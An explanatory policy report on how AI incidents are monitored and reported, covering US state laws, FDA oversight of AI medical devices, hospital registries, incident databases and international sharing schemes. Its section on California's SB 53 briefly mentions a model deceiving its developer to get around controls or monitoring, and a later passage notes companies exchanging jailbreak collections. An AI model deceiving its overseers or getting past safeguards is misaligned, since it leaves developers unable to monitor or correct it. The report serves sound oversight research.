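US law has no general equivalent of the EU's duties. California and New York regulate the developers of the most powerful models, and federal bodies have rules for particular sectors.

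California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires these developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Sidhu and colleagues set out the four kinds of incident that count:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their alteration or theft, that results in death or injury
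- harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk

Deception is the only one of the four kinds of incident that can be reportable before anyone is harmed, though it does not count if it occurs in a test designed to provoke it. Under California's definition, a developer whose model weights are stolen must report the theft only if someone dies or is injured. Under the EU's code of practice, a serious security breach is reportable in itself. The break-in at Hugging Face would probably be reportable in California only if the models had also deceived OpenAI.

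New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act adopts California's definition. An earlier version referred to a much higher level of harm, at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025, her office said developers would have 72 hours to report an incident.

The CV-ranking program would fall outside both laws because it isn't a frontier model. New York City requires bias audits of some hiring tools, but that is not a continuing duty to report incidents. Colorado's AI law, as first passed in 2024, was closer to the EU's approach. It required deployers who discovered that a high-risk system had discriminated to tell the state's attorney general within 90 days. Lawmakers postponed the law in 2025, before that duty took effect.

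State laws also face opposition from the federal government. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot cancel a state law by itself, but the prospect of a lawsuit may discourage other states from passing similar laws.

US federal agencies have to monitor the AI they use. M-25-21, a memorandum that the White House Office of Management and Budget issued in April 2025, covers "high-impact" AI, meaning systems whose outputs are a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. Agencies must test these systems before use and monitor them afterwards for poor performance and harmful effects. They had a year to comply, after which an agency must stop using any system that falls short unless its chief AI officer grants a waiver. The agency using a system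 therefore has both the duty to monitor it and the power to act on the results. Agencies also judge their own compliance, and the memorandum sets no deadline for telling the public about a fault.

NHTSA, the vehicle-safety regulator, has required crash reports since 2021 under a standing general order. As amended in June 2025, the order gives companies five days to report the more serious crashes involving automated driving, such as those in which someone dies or goes to hospital. Companies report less serious crashes of fully automated vehicles monthly.

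Bank regulators have relied on guidance. In 2011, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency advised banks to keep checking their models after adopting them, compare predictions with outcomes, and have each model challenged by people who did not build it. This advice is closer than most AI laws to the monitoring that statisticians recommend. But it did not require banks to report faulty models by any deadline, so a regulator might learn of a problem only when its examiners visited.

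### Britain and South Korea

The UK government decided in 2023 to leave AI to existing regulators instead of passing a general law. Organisations there must usually report a personal data breach within 72 hours, but a breach means that data have been lost, altered or exposed. Biased results from a facial recognition system do not count as a breach, which may help explain why the Information Commissioner's Office heard about the bias in police searches only days before the public did.

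South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026. It requires developers of systems trained with very large amounts of computing power to manage risks throughout a system's life, monitor safety incidents and submit the results to the science ministry. Companies that offer "high-impact" AI, which includes hiring tools, must have a risk-management plan and human oversight. The Act sets no deadline for reporting an incident, whereas the EU sets one of 15 days.

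The table compares the rules that require someone to report particular events.

| Rule | Who must watch and report | What triggers a report | To whom | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Provider | Serious incident | Market surveillance authority or AI Office | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Deployer | Signs of a risk, or a serious incident | Provider and authorities | Without undue delay for a risk; immediately for an incident |
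| EU AI Act, models with systemic risk | Provider | Serious incident | AI Office, sometimes national authorities | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the code of practice |
| California, SB 53 | Developer of a frontier model | Critical safety incident | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours to an appropriate authority if danger is imminent |
| New York, RAISE Act | Large developer of frontier models | Critical safety incident | State of New York | 72 hours, according to the governor's office |
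| NHTSA standing order | Vehicle manufacturer or operator | Crash involving automated driving | NHTSA | 5 days for serious crashes; monthly for others |

### Deployers hold the data

In the EU, the Dublin firm has the main duty to analyse how its program performs, but the supermarket chain knows who applied, who got an interview and how well the new employees did their jobs. Article 72 mentions data that deployers "may" provide. Article 26 requires the chain to inform the firm "where relevant", but doesn't specify what to send or how often.

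Pooling employers' figures would help, as in the earlier hospital example. If the program shortlists 30% of men and 24% of equally qualified women, an employer with 200 male and 200 female applicants a year would need more than four years to detect the gap. A provider with figures from 20 such employers could detect it in less than three months. A provider can require these figures in its contracts, but customers may be reluctant to supply evidence that they have discriminated.

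IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, which draws on work with companies preparing for the Act, reports that many deployers regard their own duties as the vendor's job. The amended Act gives companies more freedom to use sensitive data to look for bias, but Future of Privacy Forum notes that it does not require them to look. An employer that has the data may therefore never compare how the system treats different groups, and the provider may not have the data to do so.

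### Most triggers require harm

The 15-day deadline starts only when someone becomes aware of an incident. If neither the firm nor the chain compares results for men and women, the discrimination can continue for years without either of them missing a deadline. The duty to collect data actively is supposed to prevent this, so the lack of binding detail on monitoring plans is a serious weakness.

An event may not be reportable if nobody was hurt, even if everybody notices it. Waymo's cars drove past stopped school buses without hitting anyone, so the company did not have to report it under the crash-reporting order. Sidhu and colleagues observe that well-established high-risk industries systematically collect reports of near misses, but that no widely adopted system does this for AI.

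The EU deployer's duty to report a risk is an important exception, and California's clause on deception is a narrower one. If the other triggers were extended to every near miss, companies would have to decide what counts as "nearly" causing harm, and regulators could receive far more reports than they could read. Regular totals would be more manageable. For example, Waymo could tell NHTSA each month how many stopped school buses its cars had encountered and how many they had passed illegally. Regulators could then follow the rate over time, though they would still need independent recordings to check the count.

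## How is the work divided in health care?

US law requires manufacturers of medical devices to report some near misses to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates the devices. They must report a malfunction that would be likely to cause death or serious injury if it happened again, even if nobody was hurt the first time. Several other organisations monitor AI in American hospitals, and each has information that the others lack.

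Suppose a US hospital uses a program that reads chest X-rays. Of the 20,000 X-rays the hospital takes each year, 100 show a lung tumour, and the program flags 90 of those. Then the hospital installs a new scanner that produces slightly different images, and the program flags only 80 out of 100. The manufacturer, the FDA or the hospital itself might notice the drop. Three other bodies might too: the American College of Radiology, which runs a registry of AI results; ECRI, a non-profit that investigates safety problems in health care; and the Joint Commission, which accredits hospitals.

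| Organisation | Information it has | Information it usually lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | Design, training data, complaints, sometimes device logs | Patients' later diagnoses |
| FDA | Test results from before release, reports of malfunctions and injuries, recalls | How often hospitals use the program, and its accuracy in each |
| Hospital | Images, radiologists' reports, later diagnoses | How the model works, and other hospitals' results |
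| American College of Radiology | Program outputs, reports and scanner details from many sites | Tumours that no radiologist reported, and results from sites that have not joined |
| ECRI | Confidential reports of errors and near misses | Faults that nobody noticed or reported |
| Joint Commission | The hospital's policies and procedures | The program's error rate |

### The manufacturer

Device manufacturers already have to collect feedback, handle complaints, deal with products that fail to meet requirements, and use what they learn to make improvements. But the Ohio hospital might never complain. With the new scanner, the program misses ten more tumours a year, so if ten radiologists share the work, each will see about one of them. A radiologist who spots the tumour will just put it in the report. FDA rules define a malfunction as a failure to meet specifications or perform as intended,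 and a single miss doesn't prove one because no program catches every tumour.

A manufacturer that measured accuracy regularly would not have to wait for a complaint to learn of a problem. In January 2025, the FDA published draft guidance recommending that manufacturers applying to sell an AI device describe how they will monitor its performance and respond to changes. Fenwick's *FDA Requests Public Comment on How to Measure and Manage Performance* traces how the agency moved to this approach from an earlier idea of a separate approval route for algorithms that adapt. Guidance does not bind manufacturers, even when it is final. This guidance was still a draft in October 2026, when Taylor (2026) reported in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that the agency aimed to finalise it over the coming year.

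In its *Request For Public Comment* (2025), the FDA also asked manufacturers and hospitals what they measure after release, what prompts them to look more closely and how they respond when performance falls, but it proposed no new rules. It acknowledged that many AI devices are evaluated mainly on past data or fixed benchmarks, which are "not designed to predict behavior in dynamic, real-world environments".

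Manufacturers replied that no new rules were needed. RAPS's *Industry groups urge FDA to use existing controls to monitor AI-assisted devices* quotes two trade associations, AdvaMed and the Medical Device Manufacturers Association, which argued that existing quality rules already cover monitoring after release. Olympus, which makes endoscopes, added that manufacturers already analyse device logs and complaints. Their objection is reasonable, because a second set of rules could duplicate much of the first. But the general duty to collect feedback does not explicitly require a manufacturer to find out how many tumours its program misses at each hospital. The FDA could keep the existing framework and still specify which measurements it expects for AI.

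Hospitals wanted manufacturers to do more. The American Hospital Association's *AHA Letter to FDA on AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2025) called for standards that set performance measures, thresholds for further evaluation and a duty to keep users informed. It argued that hospitals struggle to find flaws in models whose workings they cannot inspect. But the association also asked the FDA to exempt clinical decision support tools, which make recommendations that a clinician reviews independently. Depending on how the FDA defined these tools, the exemption could cover software such as sepsis alerts.

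A program that writes the whole radiology report is harder to monitor than one that flags tumours, because it can omit a finding, invent one or describe one misleadingly. In August 2026, the FDA issued a discussion paper on generative AI devices and asked for views on risk assessment, testing before release and monitoring afterwards (FDA, 2026). *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) reports that the agency received hundreds of comments. In one of them, the telehealth group ATA Action wanted manufacturers held accountable, according to *ATA Action Responds to FDA on Generative AI Medical Devices* (Pennic, 2026). The FDA also plans to draft guidance on these devices.

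### What malfunction reports can prove

For now, the FDA learns about faults mainly from reports of individual events. Manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries and the malfunctions described above. Hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries that a device may have caused, but they can choose whether to report malfunctions. The American Hospital Association points out that the form has categories for malfunction, injury and death but no fields for problems specific to AI, such as a difference between the training data and a hospital's patients.

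*As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026), a Reuters investigation reprinted by Tuoi Tre News, shows how difficult these reports are to interpret. It examined the TruDi Navigation System, which shows surgeons where their instruments are during sinus operations. Acclarent, then part of Johnson & Johnson, announced in 2021 that it had added AI to the system. The FDA had received reports of seven malfunctions and one injury in the roughly three years before the announcement, and it received at least 100 reports of malfunctions and adverse events between the announcement and November 2025. According to the reports, at least ten people were injured, and two of them allegedly had strokes after damage to a major artery.

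Reports rose from fewer than three a year to about 25. But nobody has published the number of operations. If surgeons used the system nine times as often after 2021, the rate of reports per operation would hardly have changed. The FDA also sometimes receives several reports of one event, and publicity can prompt people to report things they would previously have ignored.

Even if operations with the device became more dangerous, the AI may not be the reason. According to Acclarent, the AI identifies parts of the patient's anatomy and calculates the shortest valid path between two points that the surgeon chooses. Most of the injury reports alleged that the system had given the wrong position for the surgeon's instruments, an error that could have come from another part of the system. Two patients have sued, alleging that the AI contributed to their strokes. Integra LifeSciences, which bought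 Acclarent in 2024, says there is no credible evidence linking the system or its AI to any injury, and that the reports show only that surgeons were using it when something went wrong.

The reports do show that many people thought something had gone wrong, which is a good reason to investigate. An investigator would need the number of operations before and after the change, the software version used in each, and a recording of the screen at the time of each injury. Hospitals and manufacturers may have this information, but the FDA does not collect it on its reporting form. Recording can also be slow. The AI Incident Database (2026), a public collection of reported harms, dates one of the operations to June 2022 but did not add it until March 2026, after Reuters had published its findings.

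Reuters found at least 1,401 reports from 2021 to October 2025 about devices on the FDA's list of AI products. Only about 115 mentioned software, algorithms or programming, and many of the rest may have nothing to do with AI. The manufacturer often has the best evidence about a report, but also a reason to interpret it favourably. At least 16 reports said that Medtronic heart monitors had failed to recognise abnormal rhythms or pauses. Medtronic reviewed all 16 and concluded that its device had missed only one event, and that some of the other reports involved data display problems. It would not fully explain each case to Reuters, so outsiders cannot check its conclusions.

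The FDA has also lost some of the people who could investigate. In early 2025 it lost about 15 of the roughly 40 scientists in a unit that tried to make AI devices fail and checked whether their performance declined over time, according to current and former staff. Two former employees told Reuters that some reviewers' workload had nearly doubled. The health department said it applied the same standards as before and was still recruiting.

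Recalls are stronger evidence than individual reports because they usually mean a manufacturer or the FDA has confirmed a problem. Researchers from Johns Hopkins, Georgetown and Yale linked 60 AI devices to 182 recalls, and 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation. Faults that appear this early are more likely to have been present from the start than to have come from slow changes in patients or equipment.

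### How little testing comes first

More than 96% of AI devices reach the US market through a route called 510(k). The manufacturer shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale, and usually does not have to test the product on patients. Sandalow, Adams and Loud explain in *FDA Oversight* (2025) that the FDA designed its frameworks for devices that do not change.

Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026) looked for clinical trials of all 1,357 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by 5 December 2025 (*1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*). They linked only 34 (2.5%) to registered prospective trials, which follow patients forward in time instead of using old records. Their table classifies four of the 34 as retrospective, so the true figure may be 30. Twelve of the 34 had posted results, and three had measured outcomes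 that matter directly to patients, such as death or serious illness. Three of the 1,059 radiology devices had a registered trial. Only nine of the 34 trials reported any results by subgroup, and three reported results by race or ethnicity.

These figures probably understate the evidence. The researchers found the trials through links in the FDA's summaries of each device, so they could easily have missed a trial that began after clearance. Also, not every device needs a trial that counts deaths. Software that measures the size of the heart on a scan might need only a comparison with careful measurements by hand. But the gap is so large that a better search probably wouldn't close it. And a program that influences which patients have a biopsy can do harm even when its measurements are accurate.

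This limits what monitoring can achieve. If the Ohio hospital finds that its program still catches 90% of tumours, it knows the program works as well as it did on the first day, but not whether patients live longer because of it. Some of the extra tumours the program finds may grow so slowly that treatment does more harm than good. TechTarget's *Less than 1% of FDA-cleared AI devices tested for clinical benefits* (2026) reports that the researchers want insurers to link payment to proven benefit. They also want the FDA to require manufacturers of all but the lowest-risk AI devices to register a trial before clearance. These changes would produce better evidence but delay useful products, especially from small companies. *The Current State Of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (Mesko, 2026) reports that the number of authorised AI devices had passed 1,600 by September 2026.

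### The hospital's own checks

The hospital is the only organisation in the table with patients' later diagnoses, and it has to use them to choose which X-rays a radiologist rereads. If the radiologist instead reread a random sample of the X-rays that the program did not flag, only about one in 950 would show a missed tumour, so a sample of 500 would more likely than not contain none.

It takes much less work to start with the patients who turned out to have lung cancer, about 100 a year, and check whether the program flagged their earlier X-rays. By the formula used earlier to compare groups, the hospital would need about 126 tumours, or 15 months of cases, to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the share flagged from a known 90% to 80%. This method would miss patients whose cancer another hospital diagnosed, and some missed tumours are not found for a year or more.

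The hospital knows immediately when it has bought a new scanner, so it could test the program on images from that scanner before relying on it, without waiting for statistics. Health systems often count on the radiologist to catch the program's mistakes instead. In Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026), ECRI's chief executive, Marcus Schabacker, questions how much protection this gives. A hospital can require a clinician to look at each image and still not know how often clinicians catch serious errors, so it has to audit the reviewers as well as the program.

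### The radiologists' registry

A registry can show the hospital whether its results are unusual. The American College of Radiology launched one called Assess-AI in November 2024. According to the college (2024), it collects the results of AI programs, information about patients and examinations, and findings from radiologists' reports. It also tracks scanners, imaging protocols and software versions, and compares each site with national benchmarks and with similar sites, such as other rural hospitals. If the Ohio hospital's results worsened in the month the new scanner arrived, while other hospitals' results stayed the same, the scanner would be the likely cause.

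The registry judges a program by how well it agrees with radiologists' reports, because these are available quickly, unlike later diagnoses. This works only as long as radiologists find the tumours that the program misses. In the invented figures below, radiologists confirm every tumour the program flags.

| | Tumours flagged by program | Tumours in radiologists' reports | Apparent catch rate | True catch rate |
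|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old scanner | 90 | 96 | 94% | 90% |
| New scanner, radiologists check carefully | 80 | 92 | 87% | 80% |
| New scanner, radiologists rely on the program | 80 | 84 | 95% | 80% |

If the radiologists are careful, the program's apparent catch rate is too high but still falls by about as much as the true rate. If they have come to rely on the program, they will miss most of the tumours it misses, and the program will appear to have improved. Hospitals can guard against this by occasionally having someone read X-rays without seeing the program's output.

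Comparing sites can also miss a fault that they all share. If the program misses more tumours in women than in men at every hospital, each site will look normal against the benchmark. The registry could still find this difference by comparing results for men and women across all sites. Fornell says in *American College of Radiology expands tools to help practices evaluate imaging AI* that the registry also collects image data, which could help explain it.

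### ECRI's reports and its contract with the FDA

Staff who notice a problem can tell ECRI, which has run a free and confidential reporting network for medical technology since 1972. It recently added a way to report suspected AI errors, including near misses. ECRI says it investigates each report, tells the sender what it found and warns manufacturers, hospitals and regulators of dangers. Staff may be more willing to report a mistake to a confidential service than to a regulator, and the feedback gives them a reason to report again.

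The network depends on people noticing errors. ECRI surveyed 124 people, most of them responsible for quality, safety, risk or compliance. Over the past year, 31% had seen an AI output they believed was wrong or misleading, 34% had not, and 35% were unsure. Nine percent said an AI error had reached a patient or affected a decision about care. The sample is too small and selective to show how common errors are, but it is worrying that so many people in these roles could not say whether they had seen one.

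On 3 December 2026, ECRI (2026) announced an FDA contract to monitor how AI devices perform in use. According to *FDA Contracts Post-Market AI Monitoring Infrastructure* (Yesil, 2026), several US hospitals will join an advisory group, and ECRI will analyse more than 12 months of data from devices in use, then publish evaluation reports and interactive dashboards. Unlike the reporting network, this could reveal slow declines in performance that nobody reports.

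The project begins smaller than Yesil's description of it as a nationwide surveillance system suggests. Schabacker described the task as developing a framework for evaluation, and in November he named neither the hospitals nor the contract's value. ECRI is recruiting hospitals until March 2027. If the 12 months of data collection start after that, a full year of results will not exist before March 2028. Because the hospitals volunteer, they are likely to have more staff and better data than average. Devices may do worse at hospitals that do not take part, and the dashboards would not show it.

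### Accreditation

Accreditors cannot measure a program's errors, but they can persuade hospitals to do so. The American College of Radiology runs a recognition scheme for imaging departments called ARCH-AI. According to AHRA, an association of imaging managers, the scheme recognises departments based on their own statements that they have suitable arrangements for choosing, testing and monitoring AI, among other things. The ICE Community reports that the College and a society for imaging informatics published their first practice parameter for imaging AI in 2026, a document that sets out the steps from choosing a program to monitoring and improving it.

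The Joint Commission covers the whole hospital. In September 2025, it issued guidance with the Coalition for Health AI, whose members include health systems and technology companies. The guidance advises hospitals to make clear who is responsible for AI, monitor its quality continuously, assess risk and bias, train staff and report safety events confidentially. The guidance is voluntary, and the two organisations planned to follow it with a voluntary certification.

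Hospitals would have more reason to follow requirements for accreditation, because many US hospitals rely on it to qualify for payments from Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people. But if the Joint Commission asked only for a monitoring policy, the Ohio hospital could satisfy it with a committee that meets every month and never compares the program's output with patients' diagnoses. A better test would be to ask for the latest catch rate and what the committee did about it.

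### Britain

A British hospital would have many of the same checks, but more of them come before routine use. Since June 2025, manufacturers selling in Great Britain have had to keep a plan for monitoring each device after release. In the United States, a plan for monitoring performance is still only recommended for most AI devices. In Britain, manufacturers normally have 15 days to report a serious incident to the regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency. Patients and staff can also report problems directly to the agency through its Yellow Card scheme.

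The regulator decides whether a company may sell a device, and the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) advises the National Health Service (NHS) on whether to use it. NICE sometimes recommends a product on condition that hospitals collect more evidence while they use it, as it did in January 2025 for four programs that look for fractures on X-rays. In 2023, it decided that programs for finding lung cancer on chest X-rays needed more research before hospitals adopted them. Yesil reported in December 2026 that, under draft guidance, hospitals could use five AI tools for prostate scans only on a two-year trial basis.

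Conditional use gives the manufacturer a reason to produce evidence, because the NHS may stop using the product if there is none by the time limit. FDA clearance has no such limit. But conditional use requires hospitals to collect data while learning to use a new tool, and withdrawing a program is awkward once staff have organised their work around it.

The NHS also tests some programs on a scale that few hospitals could manage alone. One trial of breast screening, planned to include about 700,000 women, examines whether AI can safely replace one of the two specialists who normally read each scan. Smaller pilots have been slow. When the NHS funded AI for chest scans and X-rays in England, researchers at University College London found that about a third of the participating hospital trusts were still not using the tools 18 months after the contracts were due to be completed. Staff had to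 fit the software into old computer systems while doing their usual work, so even a centrally funded programme can fail to collect much evidence on time.

### Who pays, and can small hospitals take part?

Public money in the United States has gone mainly to developing methods. The FDA is paying Cognita Imaging $1.29 million to test, on a million examinations, whether a "jury" of language models can judge AI-written radiology reports (Pennic, 2026, *FDA Awards Cognita Imaging $1.29M to Validate LLM-as-a-Jury Evaluation*). PRECISE-AI, a federal research programme, funds tools that monitor and maintain AI devices automatically (Healthcare IT News, *HHS to fund AI-enabled medical device maintenance tools*). If these projects succeed, monitoring will become cheaper, but somebody will still have to pay the staff who run the tools and investigate alarms.

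Hospitals and manufacturers would each benefit if the other paid this cost. The American Hospital Association wants vendors to be responsible for how their products perform over time, while manufacturers oppose new duties. Hospitals would probably pay part of the cost either way, since vendors have often passed FDA application fees on to customers, according to the association. There is still a good argument for charging the vendor, because one team at the manufacturer can design a test for every customer, which would save 500 hospitals from each having to design their own.

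Small hospitals have the most to gain from such an arrangement. The hospital association says that rural hospitals and those serving poor patients may lack the staff to monitor AI, and that many have therefore not adopted it. Small hospitals also see too few cases to detect a problem quickly. A hospital with a tenth of the Ohio hospital's patients would see ten lung tumours a year, and would need more than 12 years to detect the fall from 90% to 80%. Fifty such hospitals that pooled their results could detect it in about three months if the cause was a software update that affected them all.

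Pooling would not reveal a fault caused by one small hospital's new scanner. Before relying on the program for any patient, that hospital could ask the manufacturer for test results from the same model of scanner, or borrow X-rays with known diagnoses from a larger hospital that already uses one.

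## How do organisations pool what they find?

Hospitals that use the same X-ray program can pool their results because they all count missed tumours. Pooling is harder for a general-purpose model because the company that runs it, the firms that build products on it and the people it harms each know different facts.

### From a model version to an injury

In *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI*, Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop (2024) sort information about released AI systems into three kinds: which products use a model and how heavily, what people do with each product, and what harms or near misses follow. They want governments to link all three, so that investigators can trace a harm to its source and choose a remedy.

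Suppose six health apps switch from version 7 of a model to version 8. A parent asks one of the apps how much liquid paracetamol to give a toddler, and the app recommends a dose ten times too high.

| Event | Who has the record | What they usually don't know |
|---|---|---|
| Six apps switch to version 8 | The company that hosts the model | What happened to the apps' users |
| One app recommends a dangerous dose | The app's developer | Whether anyone followed the advice, and whether other apps made the same mistake |
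| A hospital treats the child for an overdose | The hospital | Which app the parent used, and which model was behind it |

Suppose each of six apps leads to two overdoses in six months. No developer would conclude much from two complaints, but the six apps together have 12, up from three in the previous six months. Heavier use does not explain the rise, because the apps received about three million questions about doses in each period. The host's records show that all six apps switched to version 8 at the start of the second period. If the old and new versions were equally safe, chance would split 15 overdoses at least this unevenly only about 4% of the time. That is a good reason to test version 8 on questions about doses and to warn all six developers.

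None of this works if the hospital never asks whether the parent consulted an app, or if the developer does not store the model version with each answer. If an app runs an open model on its own computers, no outside host has records that could connect it to the other five.

Stein and colleagues suggest that governments start by asking companies for simple figures, such as how much people use a model in each industry and region, and what they use an application for. Britain has a precedent in its Office for National Statistics, which receives aggregated data from payment companies and can legally compel businesses to answer surveys.

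The evidence from other industries is encouraging but mixed. Accident investigations by transport safety boards have sharply reduced deaths, but only in high-income countries. Incident reporting in health care works best when standard corrective actions follow. Stein and colleagues leave it to future research to assess how well the different approaches work for AI.

Linking records also threatens privacy. Stein and Dunlop (2024) warn in *Safe beyond sale* that government scanning of people's chats would limit political freedom. One option they mention is to monitor usage only at businesses that deploy autonomous agents or work in high-risk industries. This would protect most private conversations, but it would cover the health apps only if lawmakers classed them as high-risk.

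### The existing channels

No existing channel links all three kinds of information. The public databases collect accounts of harm, while most other channels deal with security or with extreme risks from the most capable models, known as frontier models.

| Channel | Who runs it | Who can contribute | What it publishes | Size and state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Responsible AI Collaborative, a non-profit | Anyone | Incidents, with the reports about each | More than 2,000 reports by 2024; still growing |
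| AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor | OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries | Nobody directly; it draws on news reports | Events found in the news | Active |
| AIAAIC Repository | AIAAIC, an independent initiative | Anyone | Incidents and controversies | Active |
| Frontier Model Forum's exchange | An association of AI companies | Its member companies | Progress updates and some guidance | Six members; active since March 2025 |
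| US AI information-sharing centre | Three federal bodies are to set it up | Not settled | Not settled | Still under discussion in February 2026 |
| International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science | Government AI institutes | Its members | Work on testing methods | Ten founding members; not an incident channel |
| Paris Call | The states and companies that signed it | Its signatories | Non-sensitive test results, if they keep their promise | Nine states and nine companies on one official list; no new alert system yet |

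The number of entries in a public database depends partly on what journalists cover and how hard volunteers work. Sidhu and colleagues describe how the AI Incident Database encourages submissions with a leaderboard. The database also offers several classification schemes, because reasonable people may classify the same event differently. But its editors have not applied any scheme to the whole database, so a chart of one type of harm over time could leave out many cases.

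In 2025, the OECD published a common reporting framework with 29 criteria to make reports easier to compare. The criteria include how people were using the system, how autonomous it was, which groups suffered (such as children or businesses), and whether the system caused the harm directly or only contributed, for example because someone relied on it too much.

The European Commission's template for reports under the EU AI Act covers more precise product details, including the software version. But Sidhu and colleagues find that its questions about who was affected focus narrowly on users. In the overdose example, the user was the parent, not the child. An investigator would need both the Commission's question about the version and the OECD's broader question about who was harmed.

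The Frontier Model Forum's members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They share information about weaknesses in models, threats such as attempts to gain unauthorised access, and dangerous capabilities such as helping to make biological weapons, according to the Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026). The Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reports that members have exchanged collections of jailbreaks, which are ways to get past a model's safeguards, and that this has helped them make their models safer. Outsiders cannot check this because the exchange is confidential. A biased hiring program would almost certainly fall outside the exchange's scope, and the wrong doses probably would too.

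In the United States, President Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center. Cybersecurity Dive reports that the plan gave the job to the Department of Homeland Security, the Commerce Department's AI centre and the White House's cyber office. Seven months later, an official at CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, knew of no completion date, according to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026). IT-ISAC, an existing centre for technology companies, argues in *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information* that the current centres could do the work. Companies can already share information about AI security through a voluntary process that CISA published in January 2025 (CISA, 2025).

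The government has since started other projects. In July 2026, the White House announced a group in which AI developers and providers of essential services would share information about security flaws (Claims Journal's *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026)). Experts quoted in Geller's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026) thought the government had oversold Gold Eagle, its programme for coordinating such work, but that the programme could help organisations decide which flaws to fix first. All these American efforts concern attacks and security flaws, and none is designed to collect reports of wrong diagnoses or unfair decisions.

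### The Paris Call

President Macron of France hosted the meeting that produced the Paris Call on 9 November 2026. The Dutch government's copy, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026), lists nine states, including France, Japan and the United Kingdom, and nine companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) gives six states and ten companies. The declaration is open to new signatories (Anadolu Ajansı, *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketleri yapay zeka güvenliğine ilişkin bildiri imzaladı*, 2026), so the additional states may have signed later. That would not explain why the Dutch list omits the Japanese company Sakana AI. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

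The declaration's signatories say they are committed to information sharing and early warning, and they call rapid alert systems "essential". But the more detailed wording is weaker, as they only "recognize the value" of aligning how they classify incidents, sharing timely information about serious ones, and exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help. The text sets no deadline for sending an alert and names no organisation to receive it. Stanciuc reports that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, said the declaration lacked teeth.

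The declaration covers "material precursor signals of serious harm", which could include near misses. This wording is broader than the EU's definition of a serious incident. If the signatories build an alert system on these terms, it could warn one developer about a dangerous behaviour that another has seen in testing. It would not help with a fault that denies loans to one ethnic group, because the alerts are meant for cyber incidents, loss of control and signs of serious harm.

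### Which events count

Suppose another parent gets the same wrong dose from a health app but checks with a pharmacist, who corrects it before anyone is hurt. Whether a channel records this near miss depends on the definition it uses and on how events reach it. Sidhu and colleagues set out most of the definitions used here.

| Channel | Does its definition cover the near miss? | What would have to happen |
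|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Yes, as a "near harm event" | Someone submits it |
| AIAAIC Repository | Possibly, since it includes events that could cause harm | It becomes public |
| OECD monitor | Not as an incident, but it could count as a "hazard" | A news outlet reports it |
| EU AI Act, serious incidents | No | Someone is seriously harmed, and the Act's duties apply to the app |
| California's SB 53 | No | Something far more serious, such as a catastrophe |
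| Frontier Model Forum | Probably not | A member decides that the fault is within the agreement |

In practice, this near miss would probably appear nowhere. The parent is relieved, the pharmacist is busy, and no journalist hears about it.

Totals also depend on what a database counts as one incident. If pharmacists catch 300 of version 8's wrong doses and 12 children are hurt, a database could record 12 incidents, 312 if it includes near misses, or one if it treats the model's fault as a single incident. Sidhu and colleagues list this as an open problem. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) includes near misses in its working definition of an incident, but notes that there was no consensus definition as of July 2025. A database's larger total is therefore not evidence that it covers AI's harms better than another database does, and a rising total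 does not prove that AI is becoming more dangerous.

### Aviation's confidential reports

On 28 October 2026, Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, proposed an international pilot scheme for reporting AI incidents, modelled on aviation, where investigators study near misses as well as accidents. Wong said that most knowledge about the safety of frontier models comes from their developers, although users also see failures that no law requires anyone to report (AsiaOne, *PM Wong proposes international AI incident-reporting pilot to strengthen frontier AI safety*, 2026). Countries would first agree on incident categories and what to share. The scheme would be voluntary and has no timetable (EconoTimes, *Wong Proposes Voluntary Pilot to Share Cross-Border AI Incident Reports*, 2026).

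The best-known example in aviation is the US Aviation Safety Reporting System, to which pilots, air traffic controllers and others can voluntarily report mistakes and near misses. TinyFish's newsletter article *what the evidence list actually defines* summarises its terms. Reports go to NASA rather than the Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates aviation and can fine pilots. NASA returns the part of the form that identifies the sender and keeps no copy. The regulator waives fines for unintentional violations that people report within ten days, except in cases involving crimes, accidents or repeat offenders.

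The regulator loses little by this arrangement, because it would otherwise never have heard about many of these mistakes, and it gains information that can prevent a crash. The exclusions stop people from using a report to escape punishment for recklessness. ECRI's confidential network for medical technology follows a similar principle, though ECRI has no fines to waive.

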